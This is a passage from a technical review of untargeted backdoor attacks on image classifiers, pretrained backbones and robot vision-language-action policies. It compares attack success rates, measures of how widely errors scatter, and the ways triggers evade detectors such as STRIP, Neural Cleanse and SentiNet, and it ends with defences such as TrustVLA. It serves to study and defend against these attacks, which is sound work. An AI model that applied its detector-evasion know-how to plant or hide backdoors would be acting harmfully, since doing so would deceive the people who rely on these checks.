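In the full-range version of the attack, the model can misclassify a triggered input as any wrong class. In the narrow-range version, the sum in the loss covers only two or five classes near the true class y, with "near" defined by the attacker, so the attacker roughly controls which wrong classes the model predicts. If the set contained only the class y + 1, the attack would be an all-to-all backdoor.

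The table gives results for the full range of classes and for a narrow range of two classes. An attack in the full range succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while in the narrow range the answer has to be one of the two classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, full range | Success, full range | Clean accuracy, two classes | Success, two classes |
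|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.58% | 99.45% | 99.99% | 99.53% | 99.96% |
| GTSRB | 98.69% | 98.36% | 99.94% | 98.43% | 99.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.91% | 93.49% | 99.79% | 93.87% | 99.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.98% | 74.60% | 98.84% | 74.64% | 97.68% |

These success rates are higher than those of the watermarks, and clean accuracy fell by less than half a point. But the attacker needs full control of the training data, the model and the loss. They also have to run the trigger network on every image they want the model to misclassify, so they can't print one sticker and put it on a road sign.

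### A backdoor that also needs a prompt

Yang and colleagues attack a backbone, in their case a general-purpose image classifier that other people adapt to their own tasks. The user keeps the backbone's weights fixed and trains a visual prompt, a border of pixels added to every image. The user also assigns each of their own classes to one of the backbone's original classes.

The attacker doesn't control the prompt and has to anticipate it. In *BadBone*, the attacker first trains a prompt on data similar to the user's. They then hold it fixed and train the backbone on triggered images with false labels, clean images from the user's task, and images from the backbone's original training. They do both steps twice. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on all three groups of images, so only the false labels could make the backdoor untargeted.

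Yang and colleagues compared two rules for the false labels on one backbone, with CIFAR-10 as the user's task.

| Backbone | Errors on clean images | Errors on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 45.9% | 50.9% |
| Random wrong class | 18.2% | 65.1% |
| Next class | 13.9% | 92.4% |

The backbone without a backdoor does poorly even on clean images, because only the prompt prepares it for the task. The attack trains the backbone on similar images, which makes it much better at the task and could make it more attractive to users. The trigger's effect is therefore clearest within each row. With random labels, the trigger raises the error rate from 18.2% to 65.1%, still well below the 90% that guessing would give. Random labels may be harder to learn than a consistent rule, as Guo and colleagues suggested for robot policies.

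The next-class rule produces an all-to-all backdoor, which is what *WaNet* (2021) calls an attack with the same rule. Yang and colleagues used this rule for all their main "untargeted" results, in which 92.4% to 97.8% of triggered images were misclassified across three backbones and three tasks. Those figures therefore describe an all-to-all backdoor, and the evidence for an untargeted one is the 65.1% result from a single backbone and task.

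A next-class rule isn't always easy to learn either. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) planted ten triggers in CIFAR-10 at once. When 10% of the data was poisoned, average success was 98.5% with one shared target class and 88.0% with the next-class rule. When 0.2% was poisoned, the averages were 33.3% and 3.0%. They also tried random labels, but these represented separate attackers with different targets, so we can conclude little about untargeted attacks from those results.

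Yang and colleagues say that the *BadBone* trigger does nothing unless the user has also added a prompt. As evidence, they report that a backbone has the same error rate on triggered images from its original task with or without the backdoor, 30.62% for ResNet18. However, the backdoored ResNet18 had an error rate of 34.1% on that task without the trigger. The trigger is unlikely to have made the model more accurate, so the 30.62% may be a mistake.

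The attacker also has to know roughly what the user's task will be, and the user has to follow the recommended assignment of classes. When Yang and colleagues prepared the next-class attack with a set of photographs different from the user's, the share of triggered images misclassified fell from 92.4% to 74.7%. Clean accuracy was 46.6%, compared with 54.1% for a backbone without a backdoor.

### How the methods compare

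| Method | What the attacker controls | Choice of wrong answer | What the training or design optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-label watermark | Training data | None | Ordinary loss on random labels |
| Clean-label watermark | Training data, and a stand-in model to design the noise | None | Errors and entropy on triggered images |
| Evasion Loss | Classifier training and a trigger network | None intended | Distance from the correct answer |
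| *CUBA*, full range | Classifier training and a trigger network | None | Equal probabilities for all wrong classes |
| *CUBA*, narrow range | Classifier training and a trigger network | A small set of classes | Equal probabilities within the set |
| *BadBone*, random labels | Backbone training, with data like the user's | None | Ordinary loss on random wrong labels |
| *BadBone*, next class | Backbone training, with data like the user's | One class for each true class | Ordinary loss on the next class |
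| Separation term | Model training | None | Distance between triggered and clean features |

An attacker who can only alter a dataset is limited to the two watermark methods. An attacker who controls training can use *CUBA*, which offers higher success rates and optional control, to some degree, over which classes the errors fall into. All the methods in the table except the separation term require the attacker to know the classes of the task, because they assign labels or compare the probabilities of particular classes.

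## Do the wrong answers really scatter over many classes?

An untargeted attack trains a model to misclassify triggered inputs without specifying the wrong class, so the model may give the same wrong answer every time. If the model has a fixed list of classes, a tester can check for this by adding the trigger to many images of one class and counting how often the model predicts each class. Two papers each reduce such counts to a single number, and both numbers are easy to misread.

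### Entropy within each true class

To test their dataset watermarks, Li and colleagues compute, for each true class, the share P_i of its triggered images that the model assigns to each class i, and then the entropy of these shares, −Σ P_i log P_i. This is the formula from the clean-label watermark, applied to the model's final answers instead of its probabilities. They average the results over all true classes, giving more weight to classes with more images. With ten classes, the measure ranges from 0, if all the images of a class get the same answer, to 2.30, if the answers are spread evenly.

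Counting within each true class matters because the wrong answers from an all-to-all backdoor can look scattered when pooled. Under the next-class rule that Yang and colleagues use, each of ten equally large classes receives a tenth of the answers, so the pooled answers are spread perfectly evenly, with an entropy of 2.30. But all images from the same true class get the same wrong answer, so the entropy within each class is 0.

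The table gives the entropy for the two watermarks and four targeted attacks. Two of the targeted attacks, Label-Consistent and Sleeper Agent, leave the labels of the poisoned images correct. The table also converts each entropy into the number of equally common answers that would give it, which is e raised to the power of the entropy.

| Attack | Entropy, CIFAR-10 | Equally common answers (of 10) | Entropy, ImageNet | Equally common answers (of 50) |
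|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, targeted | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| WaNet, targeted | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| Label-Consistent, targeted | 0.93 | 2.5 | 1.22 | 3.4 |
| Sleeper Agent, targeted | 1.01 | 2.7 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Clean-label watermark | 1.26 | 3.5 | 2.40 | 11 |
| Random-label watermark | 2.25 | 9.5 | 2.72 | 15 |

On CIFAR-10, the answers of the random-label watermark scatter almost as widely as they can, with an entropy of 2.25. An attack that always succeeds can't exceed log 9, or 2.20, because it never gives the right answer and so has only nine classes to spread over. Li and colleagues point out this conflict between dispersion and success. The attack with the highest entropy is therefore not necessarily the best one.

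The clean-label watermark scatters the model's answers much less. Its entropy of 1.26 could mean that the answers are divided evenly among three or four classes, or that one class gets 70% of them and the other nine share the rest, which gives 1.27. The two targeted attacks with correct labels have entropies almost as high, at 0.93 and 1.01. Li and colleagues explain that such attacks have trouble sending every image to the target class. That is probably right, but it means that their clean-label watermark scatters answers only slightly more than a targeted attack that partly fails. They conclude that nobody can use their watermarks to control a model's predictions. The measurements support this much better for random labels than for clean ones.

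The entropy of the clean-label watermark also varied with trigger size, from 0.71 to 1.79 over six sizes. With the largest trigger, the model misclassified 98% of the images, but the entropy was only 1.10.

The ImageNet values need more caution. The success rates reported with them are all multiples of 2%, so the test probably used only the 50 images of a single class. Fifty images are very unlikely to spread evenly over 50 classes, so even a model that answered completely at random would have an average measured entropy of about 3.3, below the theoretical maximum of 3.9. The random-label watermark's 2.72 is still well below 3.3.

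The measure also counts mistakes that have nothing to do with the trigger. On ImageNet, Sleeper Agent sent only 6% of triggered images to its target class, yet its entropy was 1.09. The model gets 43% of clean images wrong, and those mistakes probably account for much of the spread. Even without a trigger, a model that is right 67% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten other classes has an entropy of 1.39. Li and colleagues don't report the entropy of a model without a watermark, so we can't tell how much of the scatter on ImageNet comes from the trigger.

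### The dispersion score in *CUBA*

Wu and Zhang use a different measure. They take the successful attacks, work out the share p_j that ended in each class j, and compute

dispersion score = 1 − √( Σ (p_j − 1/K)² / K )

where K is the number of classes the attacker allows. The part after the minus sign is the standard deviation of the shares. If all the shares are equal, the standard deviation is 0 and the score is 1.

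The score stays well above 0 even when the attack collapses into a single class. With ten classes, one share is then 1 and the other nine are 0. The squared differences from the mean of 0.1 are 0.81 once and 0.01 nine times, which average 0.09. The standard deviation is therefore 0.3, and the score is 0.7. Wu and Zhang give the same minimum, although the last line of their derivation has 9/10 under the root where it should have 9/100.

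In general, the lowest possible score is 1 − √(K − 1)/K, which rises with the number of classes, K. It is about 0.85 for the 43 classes of GTSRB and 0.90 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, so scores from different datasets are not comparable. The table shows what the full-range results could mean. The fourth column assumes that one class gets the most answers and the others split the rest evenly. The last column assumes that the answers are spread evenly over some of the classes and never fall in the others.

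| Dataset | Lowest possible score | Score of *CUBA* | Share of a single favourite | Or: even spread over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 | 0.907 | 38% | 5.4 of 10 classes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 0.927 | 32% | 6.5 of 10 classes |
| GTSRB | 0.85 | 0.985 | 12% | 31 of 43 classes |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.90 | 0.971 | 30% | 10 of 100 classes |

On CIFAR-10, the answers clearly don't all go to one class, but the most common class gets 32% of them, more than three times an even share. The CIFAR-100 result is arguably worse, despite its better score, because a model that used only about ten of the 100 classes would score the same. Wu and Zhang's conclusion that their attack achieves a "uniform distribution of misclassifications" is too strong for any of these datasets except perhaps GTSRB.

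The narrow-range attacks come closer to an even split. On CIFAR-10, the score is 0.958 with five allowed classes and 0.984 with two. By the same conversion, the most common class gets about 28% of the answers with five classes, where an even share would be 20%, and 52% with two, where an even share would be 50%.

Wu and Zhang also don't say whether they pooled images from all the true classes when computing each score. If they did, a next-class backdoor would score a perfect 1 on a balanced test set, so we could learn little from a high score about how predictable the answer is for any one class. If they instead computed the score within each true class and averaged, even a perfect attack would score below 1. A model that never gives the right answer and spreads its answers evenly over the nine wrong classes would score only 0.967. A score of 0.927 would then correspond to the most common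 answer making up about 30% of the total.

### The collapse of the Evasion Loss attack

Wu and Zhang do give the full counts for an earlier attack by Xue and colleagues, whose Evasion Loss pushes triggered images away from their true class without specifying a target class. When Wu and Zhang ran it on 1,000 triggered images of class 1, the model assigned 890 to class 6, 97 to class 0, three to class 3, and two to class 5. It classified the other eight correctly.

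Their dispersion score for this result is 0.7325, barely above the minimum of 0.7. The entropy of the counts is 0.40, equivalent to about one and a half equally common answers. The random-label watermark has an entropy of 2.25. However, the attack looks excellent by success rate alone, since 99.2% of the images got a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues warned in 2022 that training a model only to misclassify triggered images may not scatter its wrong answers over many classes, because a targeted backdoor also maximises the error on those images when the target differs from the true class.

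Wu and Zhang attribute the collapse to a "shortcut". They argue that the loss only requires triggered images to leave the true class, so the easiest solution is to move each one to the nearest wrong class. The general idea is convincing, but the counts fit "nearest" poorly. Wu and Zhang don't name the dataset, but it is probably CIFAR-10, which has ten classes with 1,000 test images each. In its standard numbering, class 1 is cars, class 6 is frogs and class 9 is trucks, so the model classified 890 triggered cars as frogs and none as trucks, even though trucks look more like cars. Frogs might still be the nearest class to triggered cars inside this model, but Wu and Zhang report no distances to show it. The counts fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the loss favours whichever wrong class is slightly ahead early in training.

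We would need the counts for the other nine classes to choose between these explanations. If the model classified triggered images of every class as frogs, the attack would have turned into an ordinary targeted backdoor, as Wu and Zhang say it does. If it classified cars as frogs but each other class had its own most common wrong label, the attack would be closer to an all-to-all backdoor.

The original results suggest that triggered images don't always collapse into one class. A complete collapse would cap the success rate on CIFAR-10 at 90%, but Xue and colleagues reported 96.48% with ResNet-18. If they tested all ten classes equally, at least 65% of the triggered images from the class predicted most often must have been assigned to other classes. Their 89.72% with VGG-16, however, is consistent with a complete collapse.

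The test also covers only one class and comes from a paper that presents a competing attack, though Wu is an author of both papers and so knew the older attack. The comparison with *CUBA* is uneven, since the 0.7325 describes one true class, while the 0.927 may be a pooled figure. For their own attack, Wu and Zhang show the probabilities for three images from each of two classes, but no counts like those for the Evasion Loss. Still, 890 out of 1,000 is far too lopsided to be an accident of sampling, and it is good evidence that an attack designed to be untargeted can be highly predictable in use.

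### Who can predict the answer?

Both measures describe how well someone could guess the wrong answer from the true class alone, but an attacker often knows more than that. An attacker who trained the model can keep a copy and run a triggered image through it before using the image. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image, so the attacker can see the answer in advance.

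Even if the errors spread evenly over nine wrong classes, an attacker who wants one particular answer can test a few dozen photographs, or a few dozen positions for the trigger, in advance and use one that works. High dispersion protects better when the attacker can't control the exact image, for example when a camera on a moving car takes it. It also protects against outsiders who learn the trigger but can't query the model.

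### What distance between features implies

A separation term contains no wrong labels and no measure of dispersion, so any scatter has to come from the way training moves the features. Let Δ be the displacement of one image's features when the trigger is added, φ(x′) − φ(x). The average squared distance, which *BadVLA* rewards, splits exactly into two parts:

average of ‖Δ‖² = ‖average Δ‖² + average of ‖Δ − average Δ‖²

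The first part is the shift shared by all triggered images. The second measures how much the displacement varies from image to image. Training rewards both equally, but they affect the answers very differently. In the earlier example with two features, adding (0, 4) to every image's features and reversing the sign of every feature both give an average squared distance of about 16. The shift sends every image to class 2, but the reversal has no common part and scatters the images of each class over both wrong answers.

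The distance between triggered and clean features therefore doesn't show whether the wrong answers scatter over many classes. A large shift shared by all triggered images is likely to concentrate the answers in a few classes, because it can outweigh the differences between images that would otherwise lead to different answers. The answers can scatter when the shift varies from image to image, but they may not, since the shifted features may all end up on the same side of a decision boundary.

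The published measurements don't show whether triggered inputs all have nearly the same features or very different ones. In *BadVLA*, the cosine similarity of 0.21 compares each triggered input with its own clean version, and could take that value in either case. The similarity between triggered versions of different scenes would distinguish the two cases, but the paper doesn't report it.

The limited indirect evidence suggests a common shift. In Li and colleagues' tracker study, triggered frames tended to cluster in the plots of all three backdoored trackers. If Fu and colleagues are right that the trigger adds a shared component that masks the details of the scene, the later layers of a robot policy receive similar input whatever the robot is looking at, so its movements should become more alike rather than more random. But Fu and colleagues compared parts of the same image, not different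 scenes. They also found that uncertainty was unusually uneven across the image in the first layers and became uniform only in the late ones. And a cluster in an inner layer's features doesn't prove that the outputs are the same, because later layers may respond to small differences within the cluster.

### What the tracker and robot studies measured

The tracker study and *BadVLA* both show that the trigger displaces the features and that the model then fails at its task, but neither measured how widely the errors spread.

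A tracker predicts a box instead of a class, so its errors can't be counted by class. Precision and overlap scores don't settle the question either, because a box that always shrinks the same way can score as badly as one that jumps around. Li and colleagues show several kinds of failure, so the errors are not all identical. A better test would record the direction and size of the error in every video and check whether they are predictable.

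An older experiment on encoders has the same gap. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), the researchers put a patch on a random 5% of the images used to train an encoder without labels, about 6,500 images. They wrote that they did not expect any one category to dominate the predictions of a classifier built on the encoder. They report that accuracy dropped by almost five points, which doesn't show whether one category dominated.

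The success rates in *BadVLA* don't distinguish a robot that freezes from one that moves at random. The difference matters because Li and colleagues' *AttackVLA* benchmark describes earlier backdoors on robot policies as mainly causing "untargeted task failures or static behaviors". *TMT* states that a triggered policy "need not produce a fixed target output" from one moment to the next, but it offers this as a reason why detectors for classifiers don't carry over to robots, not as a measurement of what triggered policies do.

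*BadVLA* shows example paths of the robot's arm, with detours and irregular movements, and argues that the backdoor doesn't simply insert a fixed action. The paths are weak evidence for this. Each movement affects what the camera sees next, so even a policy that added the same small push to the left at every step would trace different paths from different starting positions, and some would look erratic.

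A direct test would be fairly easy on OpenVLA, which outputs seven numbers, each from 256 possible values. A tester could add the trigger to recorded camera images, group the images by the correct value, and compute the entropy of the policy's outputs in each group. Using recorded images would keep the robot's earlier mistakes from affecting later images. If the entropy were near zero, the trigger would be producing a fixed response that an attacker could learn and exploit.

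## Why do detectors built for targeted backdoors miss untargeted ones?

STRIP, Neural Cleanse and SentiNet, three detectors for image classifiers, rely on the regularity that a single target class creates. An untargeted backdoor may not create that regularity, especially if its wrong answers scatter widely across classes. But some tests of untargeted backdoors also used a more complicated trigger, so it is hard to tell whether the trigger or the lack of a target caused the detector to miss the backdoor.

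### STRIP: blending an image with others

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each input while the model is in use. When an image arrives, the detector makes 100 copies, blends each with a different clean image and runs them all through the model. Blending a clean image of an 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 changes the model's prediction from copy to copy. But if the 8 carries the trigger of a backdoor whose target is 7, the model predicts 7 every time.

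For each copy, the detector computes the entropy of the model's probabilities in bits, then averages the results. With ten classes, the entropy ranges from 0 to log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The detector flags an image if its average falls below a threshold.

The defender needs only clean images to set this threshold. In one test on CIFAR-10, clean images averaged 0.97 bits with a standard deviation of 0.30. Gao and colleagues assumed a normal distribution and chose a threshold of 0.28 bits, which would mistakenly flag 1% of clean images. All 2,000 triggered images fell below it.

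An even spread over ten classes is far above 0.28 bits, so the detector would not flag it. But scattered answers alone are not enough to escape, as four imaginary models with ten classes show:

| Output for the blended copies | Average of the copies' entropies (STRIP) | Entropy of the averaged output | Flagged at 0.28 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of the same class every time | 0 | 0 | Yes |
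| Certain every time, but of different classes, evenly over all ten | 0 | 3.32 | Yes |
| 55% for the same class every time, 5% for each of the others | 2.42 | 2.42 | No |
| 10% for each class every time | 3.32 | 3.32 | No |

Gao and colleagues describe STRIP's measure as the randomness of the predicted classes, but their formula measures how unsure the model is about each copy of the input. STRIP therefore flags a model that confidently predicts a different class for each copy, and misses one that always predicts the same class with only 55% confidence. Having no target helps an attacker evade STRIP only if it also makes the model unsure.

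The untargeted attacks that researchers have tested against STRIP tend to make the model unsure, because their designs favour evenly spread probabilities. Wu and Zhang ran STRIP on their *CUBA* models for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The entropies of triggered images overlapped with those of clean images or were higher, so no low-entropy threshold could separate them.

Wu and Zhang think the lack of a target explains this result. Their trigger could also explain it. Blending may weaken a faint pattern until it no longer works, and the triggered image would then behave like a clean one. Gao and colleagues did detect a trigger that was 90% transparent, missing only 0.10% of triggered images, but they used the same pattern on every image, whereas the *CUBA* triggers differ from image to image.

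The untargeted dataset watermarks provide a better test, because Li and colleagues compared them with a targeted BadNets backdoor that used the same black-and-white square. Over 100 triggered CIFAR-10 images, the average entropy was 0.0093 for BadNets, 1.54 for the random-label watermark and 1.20 for the clean-label one. The clean-label watermark's training data contains noise that differs from image to image, and Li and colleagues also argue that this variation in the trigger naturally lets the watermark evade STRIP. But they tested the model with the fixed square, so a more complicated trigger can't explain the difference in entropy.

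They give no entropies for clean images, so we can't tell how much the two groups overlap. The watermarks' averages are about 1.9 and 0.8 standard deviations above the mean for clean CIFAR-10 images in Gao and colleagues' test, which used a different network. A perfectly even output would be nearly eight standard deviations above that mean, and a defender who also flagged unusually high entropies would easily catch it. The attacker therefore does best if the network's outputs are about as uncertain for triggered images as for clean ones. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes this problem in an attack that gives blended images random labels during training. The entropies of clean and triggered images overlap, but both are abnormally high.

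A targeted backdoor can evade STRIP too. In the same paper, the attackers added terms to the training loss that made the entropies of clean and triggered images nearly identical. The backdoor still worked on 95.16% of triggered images, down from 99.97%, and clean accuracy fell from 99.12% to 97.36%. *MISA* (2021) shows overlapping entropies for some targeted backdoors in models that classify road signs and clothing. In some cases, the model no longer recognised the trigger after blending.

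### Neural Cleanse: searching for a small trigger

Neural Cleanse examines the model itself, so a defender can run it before putting the model to use. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, consider each class t in turn and search for a pattern and a mask m that minimise

average of ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ × |m|

Here x′ is a clean image x with the pattern added. The mask m sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, and |m|, the sum of the mask's values, is roughly the number of pixels covered. The search adjusts λ so that the model assigns more than 99% of the images with the pattern to class t. In a model without a backdoor, this usually takes a large pattern. If t is the target of a backdoor with a small trigger, a pattern no larger than the trigger is enough.

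The defender then looks for a class whose pattern is unusually small. A pattern's anomaly index is its distance from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. Suppose the patterns for ten classes cover 12, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 pixels. The median size is 97.5 and the median distance is 12.5, so the smallest pattern has an index of 85.5/18.5, or 4.6. Wang, Yao and colleagues treat a class as a likely target if its pattern is small and its index is above 2. In their main tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3 and all the clean models had one below 2.

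Suppose that the 12-pixel trigger sends each image to a random wrong class. Adding it to every image would send only about a tenth of them to any particular class, far short of 99%. The search therefore has to find a larger pattern for every class. If the smallest were 75 pixels, its index would be 1.2 and the model would pass.

When Wu and Zhang ran Neural Cleanse on *CUBA*, the index was 1.2 on MNIST, 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on GTSRB. This fits the explanation above, but they attribute the result to their complex triggers, which are hard for the search to reconstruct. Other evidence supports their explanation. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) points out that Neural Cleanse looks for a small, fixed pattern of pixels, so it doesn't work well on targeted backdoors whose trigger is a photo filter or a slight warping of the image. Wang, Yao and colleagues also found that Neural Cleanse,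 their own method, missed targeted backdoors on GTSRB when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image.

The *CUBA* triggers cover the whole image, so a targeted backdoor with the same kind of trigger might also have escaped detection. Wu and Zhang could have tested this by training their trigger network for a single target class, but they don't report that comparison.

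The watermark experiment avoids this problem too. Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern that looked like the real square from the BadNets model, but only meaningless patterns from the two watermarked models. The square was equally simple in all three cases, so the results must have differed because the models responded to it differently. Li and colleagues show only one recovered pattern per model and give no anomaly indices, so this is weak evidence.

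### SentiNet: moving the suspicious region

SentiNet also looks for a shared label, but it starts from one suspicious image. As Wu and Zhang describe it, the method uses Grad-CAM to make a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the model's answer, then cuts out the highlighted region and pastes it onto other images. If most of them get the same label, the region probably contains a trigger. With 90 other images, a targeted backdoor would cause nearly all of them to get the target label, but an untargeted one whose errors were spread evenly over nine wrong classes would produce each label only about ten times.

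An attack can evade SentiNet at either step. In an example from Wu and Zhang, the *CUBA* model classifies a picture of a ship as a truck when the trigger is present. The trigger is spread over the whole picture, and the heat map looks nearly the same with and without it, so there is no obvious region to cut out. A targeted backdoor with such a trigger would probably evade the first step in the same way. Wu and Zhang report no results for the second step, where the lack of a common label would matter.

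Li and colleagues drew heat maps for models whose trigger was the small square. The maps mainly highlighted the square for BadNets, but mostly highlighted other regions, such as the object's outline, for the clean-label watermark. For the random-label watermark, they highlighted the square in a few cases. Li and colleagues suggest that the trigger is less closely tied to the predicted label when the attack has no target. That is plausible, because the square in an untargeted attack makes the true class less likely without strongly favouring any other class. Li and colleagues also didn't paste the highlighted regions onto other images, so neither paper fully tests SentiNet.

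### Backdoors with several target classes

A backdoor can break the assumption of a single target even if the attacker chooses every wrong answer. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 models with one, two, five, eight or ten target classes. The trigger was always the same 3-by-3-pixel white square, and the image's true class determined the target. With ten targets, they mapped each class to the next one.

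They tested six defences. Two, SCALE-UP and IBD, look for images whose predicted class stays the same when the defender amplifies the pixel values or some of the model's internal parameters. ABL and V&B look for training images that the model learns unusually quickly. The table gives the attack success rate after they used each defence to try to remove the backdoor, averaged over five runs. An attack succeeds if the model predicts the target that the attacker assigned to the image's class.

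| Target classes | No defence | Neural Cleanse | SCALE-UP | IBD | ABL | V&B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 6.0% | 12.1% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 90.3% | 46.6% | 5.9% | 86.0% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 86.0% | 53.9% | 43.0% | 78.4% | 58.9% |
| 8 | 87.4% | 87.8% | 68.8% | 51.6% | 81.2% | 85.7% |
| 10 | 86.7% | 86.4% | 73.3% | 72.5% | 79.0% | 85.4% |

Neural Cleanse failed once the backdoor had two target classes. The square trigger then sends only some of the images to each target, which is well short of the 99% that the search requires. The extended version of the paper (2025) confirms this by comparing the sizes of the recovered patterns. Only the model with one target had a class with an unusually small pattern. The trigger was small and simple in every model, so its complexity can't explain the failure.

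The other defences became less effective for related reasons. With one target, the model learned the poisoned images much faster than the clean ones. With ten, it had to recognise the true class before it could give the assigned wrong answer, and early in training its loss was higher on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. IBD and V&B continued to work well with two targets, so moving from one target to two didn't defeat every defence. The sixth defence, which prunes parts of the network, still reduced the attack's success rate to 5.8% with ten targets.

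Wang, Tian and colleagues also tested backdoors with a separate trigger for each target class. IBD kept the backdoors' success rate below 40% regardless of the number of targets. Detection is therefore harder because one trigger leads to several different answers, not simply because the model has several targets.

The team stood to benefit from these results, since their paper goes on to propose a stronger attack with several targets. But the table covers older, simpler versions of the attack, and most of the defences came from a public toolbox. Gao and colleagues, who developed STRIP, reached a similar conclusion about their own method. They planted a backdoor that makes the model classify images from seven of the CIFAR-10 classes as "horse" but has little effect on ships and trucks. The entropies of triggered images still differed from those of clean ones, but a defender would need triggered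 examples to use the difference. Gao's team concluded that STRIP, Neural Cleanse and SentiNet all appear ineffective against such backdoors if the defender has no triggered images.

These results weaken the argument that an attacker should give up control of the output to avoid detection. Backdoors with two chosen targets evaded Neural Cleanse as well as those with ten, and the attacker still knew which wrong answer each class would get. An untargeted backdoor may be harder to find than one with several targets, but this experiment doesn't compare the two.

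### When the errors collapse into one class

If an untargeted attack sends most triggered images to one class, detectors for targeted backdoors should work on it. The Evasion Loss attack would be a good test. Xue and colleagues report that it is robust against defences designed to detect targeted backdoors. In Wu and Zhang's test on images of one true class, however, the model's wrong answers fell into a single class. If both findings are true of the same model, scattered errors can't explain why detectors miss the attack, and its triggers, which differ from image to image, are a more likely explanation. But the two papers may describe models that behave differently, and Wu and Zhang didn't run a detector on the model they tested.

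Detection also depends on the kind of collapse. If triggered images from every class go to class 6, STRIP should flag them, as long as the model is confident and the trigger still works after blending. Neural Cleanse should identify class 6 if some small, fixed pattern has the same effect as the trigger. If the most common wrong prediction instead depends on the true class, as in an all-to-all backdoor, the ordinary version of Neural Cleanse would probably miss the backdoor.

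Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest a version that could find such a backdoor. It searches for a separate pattern for each pair of true class and wrong class, then looks for unusually small patterns. They planted a backdoor in an MNIST model that affected only one such pair, and the modified search found it. However, this version needs many more searches, 90 instead of ten for ten classes and 1,806 for the 43 classes of GTSRB. They propose a faster way of dividing up the search but leave a detailed evaluation for later work.

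This single-pair MNIST test is the closest match to the collapse that Wu and Zhang observed, though the test's trigger was presumably much easier to reconstruct. Even the search over pairs would probably miss the random-label watermark, because the watermark's trigger doesn't send most images of any class to the same wrong label.

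## Which defences do detect these attacks?

A detector that examines a model's features can flag a triggered input as unusual, whatever wrong answer the trigger produces. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) explains that a hidden layer should compute considerably different features for a triggered input and its clean version, because only one contains the trigger. A survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), lists the signs that defenders look for, such as a separate cluster of triggered inputs, a neuron that responds too strongly, or a direction in which triggered features all shift. None of these signs requires the attack to have a target class. A separation term enlarges the difference between triggered and clean features, so it should make a backdoor easier to detect.

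The defender, however, never sees the clean version of a triggered input, so they have to learn what normal features look like from other clean inputs and measure how far a new input departs from them. In the earlier two-feature example, adding (0, 10) moves an image of class 1 from (2, 0) to (2, 10), far from the clean images of every class. Reversing the signs of both features moves another image from (2, 0.3) to (−2, −0.3), which is 4.04 from where it started but only 1.75 from a typical image of class 3, so a detector could mistake it for an image of that class. A large displacement reveals a backdoor only if it takes the input outside the region that clean inputs occupy. The separation term often pushes triggered inputs out of this region because it has no upper limit, but the loss doesn't require them to leave it.

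### TrustVLA: finding the trigger and painting over it

Fu and colleagues built TrustVLA for robot policies. It uses the effect described earlier, in which a trigger makes the policy's uncertainty nearly uniform across the camera image. Each time the policy chooses a movement, TrustVLA computes five statistics from the uncertainty and the evidence total E, which measure whether uncertainty is unusually low, whether evidence is unusually high, and whether uncertainty in the first layer varies unusually across the image. It compares each statistic with its normal range in clean runs, adds up the deviations, and raises an alarm if the sum is higher than in nearly all clean runs. The defender needs only clean runs to set these ranges and the alarm threshold, not triggered examples.

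After an alarm, TrustVLA looks for the cause. The policy divides the image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. TrustVLA picks out patches that receive much more attention in the late layers than in the network as a whole, groups them into small regions and covers each region in turn. If covering a region of at most 16 patches brings the sum back to normal, TrustVLA fills in that region to match its surroundings and gives the policy the repaired image. If no small region does this, TrustVLA treats the input as unsafe and doesn't attempt a repair.

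The covering step matters because attention alone does not reliably identify the trigger. A soup can that the robot is supposed to grasp also attracts attention. In a separate test, the policy completed 74.0% of triggered tasks with attention alone and 88.4% with the full method.

The table shows the main results for the *BadVLA* attack on OpenVLA, with 500 clean and 500 triggered runs in each group of tasks.

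| Group of tasks | Triggered runs detected | Success, triggered, no defence | Success, triggered, TrustVLA | Success, clean, TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different arrangements | 500 | 0.0% | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| Different objects | 500 | 0.0% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Different goals | 489 | 0.0% | 88.6% | 97.8% |
| Longer tasks | 500 | 0.0% | 84.0% | 92.8% |

TrustVLA detected 1,989 of the 2,000 triggered runs and raised no alarm in 2,000 clean ones. Fu and colleagues define attack success as the share of the clean success rate that the trigger removes. TrustVLA reduced average attack success over the four task groups from 100% to 7.0%. On the longer tasks, for example, attack success with TrustVLA was (92.8 − 84.0)/92.8, or 9.5%. Compressing the images or adding noise to them left the average at 100%.

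Detecting this backdoor is easier than locating its trigger. Most of the remaining failures happened after the system had correctly detected the attack. When Fu and colleagues gave the system the trigger's location, the policy completed 96.1% of triggered tasks on average, compared with 90.2% when the system had to find it on its own.

TrustVLA also detected all 2,000 triggered runs with Zhou and colleagues' backdoor, which has no separation term. The detector therefore doesn't depend on a separation term, though one may make a backdoor easier to detect. Both attacks use a small visual trigger, the kind TrustVLA was designed for.

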